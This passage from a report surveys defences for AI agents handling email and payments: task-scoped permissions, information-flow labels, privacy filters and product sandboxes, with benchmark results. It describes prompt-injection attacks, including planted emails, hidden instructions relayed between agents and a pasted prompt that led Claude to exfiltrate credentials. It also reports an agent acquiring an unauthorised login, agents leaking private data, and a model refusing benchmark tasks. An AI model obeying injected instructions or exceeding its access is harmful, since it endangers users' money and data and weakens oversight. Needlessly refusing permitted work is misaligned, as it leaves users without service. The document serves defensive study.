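Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all showed the same drop from 25% to 0% between the last two settings because of how the test was designed. Iyer and Babu had built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, or 25%, and the rate fell to 0% because no model can call a tool that the software withholds. The test shows that the gate works as intended, but not how accurately anyone could describe a real bank's tools.

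It also shows two ways the gate can fail. With λ set to 0.5, the software wrongly withheld a tool in half of the tasks that needed a risky tool. When attackers could forge the authorisation, their success rate went back up to 25%. The benchmark treats an email's metadata as verified, so opening the email can be enough to confirm the recipient of a reply. A real mailbox accepts mail from anyone, so it would need a stricter check.

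Once the payment tool is visible, the gate doesn't check the details the model enters, so the assistant could get the tool at the right moment and still pay the wrong account.

### Permission groups

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses OAuth scopes, the permission groups that services already offer. It arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope sits below another if it allows a subset of the other's operations. The agent submits a plan of its intended calls, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows.

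Suppose a plan has to list calendar events and read the calendar's settings. In this example, which uses invented numbers, one scope covers both tasks and allows 12 operations. Two narrower scopes cover one task each and allow four and three operations. The solver picks the two narrower scopes because their operations add up to seven instead of 12. Real scope hierarchies are harder to search by hand, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch.

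The user then refuses the scopes or allows them once, until the session ends, or permanently. The agent never receives the user's real credentials, so it can't submit a harmless plan and then bypass the checks.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves, using artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more operations than the solver's, depending on how complex the requests were. When requests involved several services, Qwen3, a smaller open model, chose scopes that allowed more than twice as many operations as the solver's. Newer models may choose better, but the solver adds only 1% to 6% to the running time and always finds the least permissive scopes by its own measure.

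A study of the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected them to other services in 2025 found six cases of excessive access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only had features for reading messages, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete them. Those scopes covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope's evaluation measures permissions, speed and the burden on users, but not how often attacks succeed or tasks are completed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted, and permission to read mail covers all twelve years of it.

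### Policies written for each task

Rules about arguments can be much narrower than scopes, but no one could write them by hand for every request. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model sees the user's request, the tools' documentation and other information that the developer trusts, such as file names and the user's list of email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions. The policy states which tools the agent may use, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy, so nothing the agent reads later can change the rules.

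In the test with 20 tasks, the agent completed 14.0 on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Some of the difference arose because Conseca wrongly blocked steps that a task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent failed to find another way. The security test consisted of one planted email containing a request to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain address. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. The result is promising, but one attack is too few to estimate a success rate.

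Conseca doesn't work well for requests such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because the permissions depend on an email that the policy writer isn't allowed to read.

Progent, the system built by Shi and colleagues, updates the policy as the agent works. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. In the Slack example, this policy allows only a search for the to-do email. After a tool returns relevant information, the model can propose a new policy. For instance, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict messages to that name. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and gives the agent the reason so that it can try something else.

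An attacker could use these updates to widen the agent's access, so Progent checks each one with a solver, a program that checks logical statements. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. Any other update needs approval, including one that replaces a permitted payee with a new one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with injections planted in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent, which suggests that Progent rarely blocked a call that a task needed. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

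These figures come from agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The relative reduction is still large, but fewer attacks succeeded to begin with.

The AgentDojo test also provides little evidence about limits on reading, because Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. It shows that Progent can stop an agent from sending or paying on an attacker's orders, but not that a model can work out which of a user's messages the agent needs to open, as data minimisation would require. They didn't test narrower policies for sub-agents either. Their experiment with a coordinator and six specialist agents used a single policy for the whole group, although Progent can give each agent its own.

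### Permissions on resources

A Progent rule about a calendar tool has no effect on an agent that opens the same calendar in a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) avoids this by attaching permissions to the data itself. Each application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar. Each permission combines a place in that hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A allows it only if the user's grants cover all of them. If the agent uses a browser, AC4A hides the restricted parts of a web page before the agent sees it.

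This is one of the few systems that limit what an agent can read as precisely as what it can do. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the user's June calendar could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user approved that particular flight, and it then needed separate permission to read the credit card details. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system in case studies, not on a benchmark, so there are no rates of attacks or wrongful refusals to compare.

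AC4A has some gaps that matter for payments. It can't yet express a condition such as "up to $200", and permissions last until the user removes them. On web pages, it also reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default by leaving visible any element that the configuration file doesn't mention, so a website redesign could expose data that AC4A used to hide.

Sharma and Grossman leave open how to choose good permissions. Users can set them by hand or have a language model suggest them. In YOLO mode, the model grants the agent any permission it lacks without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that this provides no security beyond a log.

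### Permissions from the wording of the task

In PAuth, the system described in "Beyond OAuth", the bank checks each payment against the user's own words. The user signs the text of the request, and every service involved receives a copy. Suppose the user writes: "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." Chase then works out for itself what transfer to expect:

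1. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. It sees no emails or web pages, so an attacker can't reach it through them.
2. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer. The recipient must be Citi, the balance must be over $1,000, and the amount must be the balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure.
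4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

If the agent tried to send $301, or $300 to someone else, Chase would ask the user first. The permission covers only this payment and expires once it is made.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. When the requests spelled out every detail, it let all 100 tasks run without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it let only 71 run, because the other 29 left something out or referred to a file. For example, "Update my rent payment" had to be reworded as an instruction to set the payment with the subject "Rent" to $1,200.

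The 71% figure is the better guide to everyday use, since people who delegate a chore often don't know the details. An agent can fill them in and ask the user to approve the revised request, but PAuth then relies on the user to read it carefully. PAuth also exposes private information, because every service involved sees the text of the whole request. If a user asks the agent to pay for a new bathroom and tell a sister about the divorce, the bank sees the part about the divorce too.

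### Permissions for the plumber's invoice

The user wants the assistant to find the plumber's invoice and pay it, but doesn't remember the amount. The assistant therefore needs two separate grants, because nobody can write the limits on the payment until it has found the bill. They might look like this, with invented limits:

| | To find the invoice | To pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Search the last 60 days and open up to five results | None |
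| Payee | None | The plumber's saved account |
| Amount | None | Exactly £180, once |
| Time limit | 15 minutes | One hour, or until the payment goes through |

While the assistant reads the mail, it can't send, delete or pay anything, so a stranger who emails the user has little to exploit. It loses access to the mail before it gains permission to pay. The user approves that permission by answering a specific question, "Pay £180 to the plumber's saved account?", which is easier to judge than a request for permission to make payments.

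The saved account matters most. It comes from the household's own records, so a forged invoice can't redirect the money. If the household has never paid this plumber, it has no saved account, and someone should ring the plumber to check the account number.

Each system would handle some parts of this task better than others. Iyer and Babu's gate could hide the payment tool until the user confirms. MiniScope could separate reading from paying if the bank offered separate scopes, but it couldn't fix the payee. Progent's rules could fix both payee and amount. But they check one call at a time, so a rule that allows a £180 payment would also allow a second one until an update removed the rule. AC4A could limit the messages but not cap the amount. With PAuth, the bank would ask the user, because the amount would come from a document that a model had to interpret.

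The limits could still be wrong. If the plumber sent the bill 70 days ago, the search will miss it. The assistant would then have to ask for a wider search, and the user would have to decide whether the request was reasonable.

### When a model writes the permissions

Several of these systems use a language model to turn the user's words into permissions. If the model misreads the request, it sets the wrong permissions, and the software that checks each call will enforce them.

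An example policy for Conseca is both too narrow and too broad. The user asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails, and the policy allows emails to work addresses if the subject contains the word "urgent". This would block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down", but the agent could send anything to any colleague by adding "urgent" to the subject. Writing rules by hand isn't reliable either, because people make mistakes too, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes in its assessment of Progent.

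An attacker might also influence the request itself. Conseca and Progent both assume the request is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste text from a web page or another untrusted source. A user who copies an email into the chat and writes "deal with this" passes a stranger's words to the model that writes the permissions.

Conseca's answer to this objection is to keep untrusted text away from the policy writer. This protects against hostile emails the agent finds during the task, but not against hostile text the user pastes in. The policy writer can also still misinterpret an honest request.

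Progent lets the policy writer see untrusted text but requires approval for any new access. The main results don't test this safeguard, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every update automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver blocked nothing, so the low attack rate of 1.0% came from GPT-4o's policies. The rate was 2.5% when they kept the first policy for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed extension. These results are good evidence that a model can write sensible policies for benchmark tasks and that careful review can catch its mistakes, but they don't show whether users would stay that careful.

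MiniScope uses a solver instead of the language model to calculate permissions, but the solver still starts from the agent's plan. If an email leads the agent to add "delete this message" to its plan, the solver will correctly find the smallest permission that allows deletion. The user then has to notice that the agent is requesting full access to Gmail when the task was to answer an email.

Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors in PAuth would only cause unnecessary questions. PAuth rejects any unexpected call, so an error would let a harmful one through only if the mistranslated program happened to match the attacker's payee and amount. This is convincing for an attacker who wants money sent to a particular account, but less so for an ordinary misunderstanding, because the agent and the bank may use similar models that make the same mistake. Suppose the user writes "pay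 the plumber £180 less the deposit, which was £50", and both models miss the deposit. The agent then requests £180, which is the amount the bank expects, and the payment goes through.

Even a badly written task permission may be safer than standing access, which would have given the agent the same permission all along. Progent also lets a person set general rules that no task policy can override, such as a ban on payments above £500. Such a rule limits the damage from a bad policy, but it has to allow the largest payment the household might reasonably make, so it would not stop the assistant from paying £499 for a £180 bill.

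## Can limits follow the data after the agent has read it?

Permission to open the plumber's email only lets the assistant read it, while purpose limitation governs what the assistant may do with the contents afterwards. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may share to arrange a delivery but should leave out of a product-support request.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder found that systems rarely put "strings" on information, meaning limits on how it can be used after it is released. Such limits are now more common, and researchers have built several systems that attach them to the data an agent handles.

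### Labels that travel with the data

The main technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before the agent sends or changes anything. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one kind of label to list who may read the data and another to mark whether it came from a trusted source.

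When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result, z:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the user and the plumber may read the plumber's email, and only the user and the sister may read the sister's. A summary of both has the readers {user, plumber} ∩ {user, sister} = {user}, so the assistant may show it to the user but not send it to anyone else. Similarly, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

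The software can then apply two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted data. It may send information only to people on that information's list of readers. The first rule stops a stranger's email from triggering a payment. The second keeps the doctor's letter away from outsiders even if the stranger has taken control of the agent.

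Language models make the labels hard to calculate. Software can't easily tell which parts of a model's input shaped its answer, so the safe choice is to give the answer the labels of everything the model has read. If the assistant reads the plumber's bill together with a message from the sister and one from a stranger, even the answer "£180" becomes untrusted and readable only by the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how this eventually gives every piece of data every label, which makes the labels useless.

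### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids much of this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and a second, without tools, reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the method with a short program for sending a reminder. For the plumber's invoice, it would work roughly like this:

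1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that searches the mail, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the search tool and stores the messages where the planning model can't see them.
3. The second model reads the messages and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a message can make it return a wrong value but can't make it send or pay anything.
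4. The interpreter tags both values with their source and with the people who may read them. Anything calculated from these values inherits the tags.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags. If the policy requires a trusted payee and the account number came from an email, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user.

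The tags fix a flaw in Willison's original design, in which an attacker could not add a step to the plan but could change the account number that the second model returned. The assistant would then have paid the wrong person while still following the plan.

The drawback is that the planning model must include every step the task might need in advance. If the plumber's email contains only a link to a customer portal, the assistant can't open a browser unless the program already includes that step.

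Results on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, give some idea of how much ordinary work this prevents. In a test for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which lets the agent plan as it goes, completed 59. The testers had to adapt both systems to the benchmark, which may explain part of the gap.

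Newer models lose less when run with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialist agents under a coordinator and ran each agent with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
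| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. It refused the other 52, possibly because it mistook the benchmark for an attack. On this test, the models whose performance dropped least with CaMeL were also the ones that needed its protection least. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect record doesn't make it immune, since attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

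They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so planning in advance caused the lost tasks. Rules about who may receive which data could block more tasks.

The few attacks that succeeded show how data can lose its labels when one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration, a user asks a team of agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeys the instruction, but it copies the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so it also sends the email. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass data separately from instructions and keep the data's labels, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the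 tasks.

Data policies are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can require that every email go to a trusted recipient, but a click might log in, delete a file or buy something, depending on where it lands. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues therefore left out data policies when they adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it, because the agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices.

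CaMeL also checks each call separately, so it has no natural way to require a later action, such as deleting a copy of a document before the task ends. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the first tool call. It can reject a plan in which some path never reaches a required step. A company could use this to enforce deletion, provided that the deletion tools work as described.

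### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1 body". The planner can pass the named item to a tool or ask a second model about it without seeing the contents.

The agent can also open the item, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules block payments and other consequential actions. This gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL does, because the agent can read the plumber's email and change its plan, but it can't then pay without approval.

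FIDES can also let the planner see very short answers. If the second model may answer only yes or no to the question "Does this email contain a bill?", an instruction hidden in the email can change the answer but can't pass a new command to the planner. The version tested on AgentDojo did not include this feature.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o. The figures are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

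| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. But with the checks on, FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nearly all of them. Many of these tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

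The test may understate how many tasks the limits would stop an agent from completing. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. A household doesn't know where an attack will come from, so it would have to distrust more of its data, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Microsoft, argues that such comparisons make the ordinary agent look better than it is, because in practice it would have to ask a person before every consequential action. The paper's agent, Prudentia, adds knowledge of the rules to FIDES so that it can take them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent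 that had to ask. Users can also vouch for a whole email, so an emailed to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten.

Prudentia doesn't let users release private data in the same general way. Kolluri and colleagues prefer approval of individual calls because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. However, their rules let the agent send data to someone who isn't on the data's list of readers if the decision to send rests on trusted information. That condition stops attackers from stealing data, but an agent that nobody has attacked could still tell the bank far more than it needs.

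### Choosing what each recipient should get

Some assistants try to prevent such oversharing by applying contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should move according to the norms of its setting. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), an early example, uses two models. The first selects the data that the user's task requires. The second deals with the outside party and has access only to that data. A restaurant might receive the user's name and phone number but not their medical history.

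The selection happens before the outside party says anything, so a dishonest party can't influence it. In one test, the outside party claimed it needed the user's data to save Earth from an alien invasion. When the questions were honest, an ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. Under attack, it protected 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. If the outside party has a good reason to ask for something else, the assistant has to go back to the user.

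These tests used invented profiles with neat entries such as "dietary restrictions: peanut allergy", and each conversation had only one question. A mailbox is much harder to sort because a single email can contain facts meant for different people.

Later designs make the decision in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that writes a card stating who is involved, what type of data the form requests and for what purpose, then decides whether to fill in each field. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 system with one firewall against manipulation by incoming messages and another against leaks in outgoing messages. The system reduced both manipulation and leaks without making the agent worse at its tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains the model itself to finish a task while disclosing as little as possible,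 and reports better results than with other training methods.

Recent agents still overshare. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In a single run, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest share of the 12, while Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. Running each task five times raised these rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent included details from the candidate's background check.

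When agents should have protected information, they leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time on average and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. A card number is sensitive almost everywhere, but a preference may be fine to share with one person and not another.

Everyday leak rates are probably lower, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needed no other documents. But they avoided disputed cases by counting a fact as protected only if a language model judged it so from all three of the viewpoints it was given, those of someone strict about privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned.

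*Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy, so fixed filters are not enough. For example, an assistant that shares the user's travel dates with a plumber might seem helpful to one household and reckless to another.

### Memory between tasks

Memory makes oversharing easier, because data the assistant read for one task is still available during the next. *InferPriv* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models with long-term memory often included irrelevant memories in their answers.

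*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a benchmark, CIMemories, that tests whether models can tell which memories belong in a task. The benchmark gives a model an invented person's history and a task, such as applying for a bank loan. The person's income is necessary for the application, but their medical history is inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* also found that further training on harmless material can make a model worse at this distinction. A company that relies on the model's judgement would therefore have to retest the model after every update.

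An agent can also reveal information gradually in conversation. *Loose Lips* (2026) studies this with pairs of agents that both have memories. Suppose the plumber's booking agent asks whether Tuesday is convenient, then why not, and then whether the user will be well enough by Friday. Each question is reasonable for arranging a visit, but together the answers could reveal that the user is having an operation.

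In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie proposes limiting memory in advance. An assistant would remember things only during a task unless the user turned on longer-term memory. Each stored item would have a purpose and an expiry date, such as "trip planning, 30 days". Deleting an item would also delete copies in summaries, caches and embeddings (numerical versions of text used for searching).

The assistant could keep the plumber's account number for a year to pay the plumber's bills, and delete the rest of the email after the payment. But strict purposes, like separate memories, would block some helpful uses of data, such as using knowledge of a knee injury to rule out a skiing holiday.

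### Which facts may reach the bank

Navaie also proposes a gate, built from ordinary software, that runs before any tool call that sends data out. It checks whether the use fits the declared purpose, whether each field is necessary, and whether the data may go to that destination and region. The gate blocks anything for which there is no rule. In Navaie's example, a travel assistant may send a hotel the city, dates and room type, but the gate removes the passport number.

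For the plumber's invoice, a rule could let the assistant send the bank four fields for the purpose "pay invoice": the payee's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. The plumber's email might also mention the new bathroom and ask the user to leave the key under the doormat.

| Fact | May it reach the bank? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber's name and account number | Yes | The bank needs them to make the payment |
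| £180 | Yes | The bank needs the amount |
| Invoice number | Yes | The plumber can match the payment to the bill |
| The household is putting in a new bathroom | No | The payment works without it |
| The key will be under the doormat | No | It concerns the visit |
| The sister has a loan | No | It comes from an unrelated message |

The gate still needs a reliable source for the purpose. If the agent declares the purpose, the gate has the same weakness as the databases that let users label their own queries. A company could instead take the purpose from the user's request before the agent reads any mail, as CaMeL does with its plan.

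Navaie's sample code also checks only field names, so an agent could write "new bathroom, key under doormat" in the invoice number field and the gate would let it through. The company could prevent most of this by accepting only a short number in that field. But some bills have no number, and the user might then want to write "bathroom repair" so that the plumber recognises the payment.

A payment also needs the trust labels, because the gate can check that the bank may receive an account number, but not that the number belongs to the plumber. Even if the agent uses the plumber's saved account, a strict policy would ask the user to confirm the £180, because the amount comes from an email.

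Labels that list who may read the data don't suit this payment well. If only the sender and recipients may read an email, as Costa and colleagues assumed for AgentDojo, the bank can't be given the amount or the account number, because the plumber didn't write to the bank. Somebody has to make an exception for these two facts. Letting the bank read the whole email would also release the details about the bathroom and the doormat, so the exception has to apply to single facts, as it does at Navaie's gate.

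### What labels miss

The bank may learn about the bathroom anyway. If the plumber trades as "Harris Bathrooms", the payee's name reveals this, and the assistant can't leave out the name. A payment to a fertility clinic reveals something about the user's health even if the assistant sends only the four permitted fields. *InferPriv* examines the same problem in everyday messages, where recipients can infer sensitive facts from small clues. For example, an email asking a friend to carry some boxes because the user can't lift anything until June suggests a recent operation.

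An agent's actions can also reveal private information. Suppose the user tells the assistant to request a life insurance quote if a letter from the doctor contains bad news. The insurer could learn something from the request, even if the request includes nothing from the letter. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this. Preventing it would mean blocking almost every outside action after the agent had read anything private, which they consider too restrictive. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in CaMeL, a value can keep its trusted tag even though untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it.

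Summaries have the opposite problem, because their labels are often too strict. If the assistant summarises a week of mail from thirty people, only the user may read the result. The assistant can't send the plumber even the sentence about Thursday's visit unless it can establish that the sentence came only from the plumber's email. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a model's output, so that software can drop the labels from the other inputs. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. It also kept nearly all the labels that mattered for detecting attacks. But a wrong estimate could release something private.

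Labels have even less effect on uses that send nothing out, such as inferring that a user is burnt out, because there is no tool call for the software to check. They also don't restrict the company's other software, which might train a model on emails in the company's logs or search the logs for households with new bathrooms, unless the company builds the labels into that software too.

Keeping the data away from the company would be more reliable. Willison points out that in CaMeL, the model that reads untrusted text can be smaller than the planning model and might run on the user's device. The company that supplies the planning model would then receive the request to pay the plumber but not the email, so it couldn't train on the message or sell the bathroom plans.

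## What do the sandboxes around deployed agents prevent?

Progent, CaMeL and FIDES come from research papers. For the agents they sell, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft rely heavily on sandboxes, which are simpler. A sandbox is an isolated environment that fixes which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. It is less precise than a label or a task policy, so if the plumber's bill and the doctor's letter are in the same accessible folder, the agent can read both. But its limits hold even when the model misinterprets the user's request or follows a stranger's instructions, because they don't depend on what the model decides to do.

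The most detailed account of such limits is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026. It separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by May 2026 it routinely granted that access.

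Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives more detail than outsiders usually get. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) complained that sandboxes seldom come with enough documentation to show how far they can be trusted. Anthropic's account is more credible because it describes the company's own failures, but it doesn't report how many attacks the sandboxes have stopped.

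### Three designs for Claude

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, and the container's files last for only one session, so Claude can't work on the user's own files where they are or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic sets these limits, so users have nothing to configure or approve. The remaining danger is mostly to Anthropic's servers and to other customers who share them, so the company focused most of its preparation on conventional server security.

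Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's own machine and needs the files, command line and network there. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands can write only inside the workspace, usually the project's folder, and have no network access by default.

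The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a programmer who used to see 100 would see 16. People may read 16 prompts more carefully than 100, but the figure measures interruptions, not safety, and an agent inside the sandbox can still ruin the whole project.

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is off by default, so users have to turn it on, and it doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. It covers commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. Blocking a folder for commands therefore doesn't block it for the file-reading tool. The sandbox also doesn't cover connections to outside tools.

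Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its users are less likely to understand the commands an agent wants to run. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on users' approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the user's own computer, the code can reach only a settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user can make the selected folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. A company's administrators can restrict which folders staff may choose.

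A household could give Cowork access to only a folder of bills. If something went wrong, the household might lose the bills, but the photographs in the next folder would be safe.

The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the model outside and left code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Their administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live.

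### OpenAI's coding agent

OpenAI's Codex does much the same work as Claude Code, but its local sandbox is on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex can write only in the active workspace and has no network access unless the user allows it. For folders without version control, which lets users restore earlier copies of files, Codex recommends read-only access.

The cloud version runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. During setup, it can download software and use passwords or other secrets. The system removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent then runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

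*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox's limits as controlled by the user, who can remove them with a setting named "danger-full-access". An employer can take this choice away. For example, OpenAI (2026) lets its own staff run Codex only in the read-only or workspace mode, and they can't override the rule.

Both coding sandboxes restrict writing and sending data much more than reading it. OpenAI designed its Windows sandbox to limit "two things: file writes and network access". Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the machine. Broad read access is practical because programs need files from all over a computer to run, but it does little for data minimisation.

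### Credentials outside the sandbox

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify who is making a request to a service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that code written by an agent can use any credentials in its environment. If the household's bank password is there, the assistant could leak it after a careless instruction from the user, through the model's own mistake, or by following instructions in a stranger's email. Nobody can build a separate defence for every such cause, but the assistant can't leak the password in any of these cases if it never enters the environment.

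In a February 2026 test that Anthropic ran on its own staff, an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Defences meant to detect departures from the user's wishes did not help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the theft.

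Current products differ in how far they follow that conclusion:

| Product | Where the credentials are |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | In the real computer's password store, outside the virtual machine |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | In files that commands can read, unless the user blocks them |
| Codex in the cloud | Available during setup, then removed |
| Azure SRE Agent | In a separate service |

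Claude Code's empty list of permitted network addresses gives some protection even when commands can read credentials. But the sandbox's limits apply only if the user turns it on.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems, has the strictest arrangement of the four. In an early test, the agent acquired a login of its own that the system had not given it. In an August 2026 article, Microsoft explains that it now keeps the agent's reasoning and the software that governs it away from the code the agent writes. That code runs in a small virtual machine. When a tool there needs to log in to a service, it goes through these steps:

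1. The tool asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a placeholder, which is worthless to any outside service.
2. It sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the virtual machine that handles outgoing traffic.
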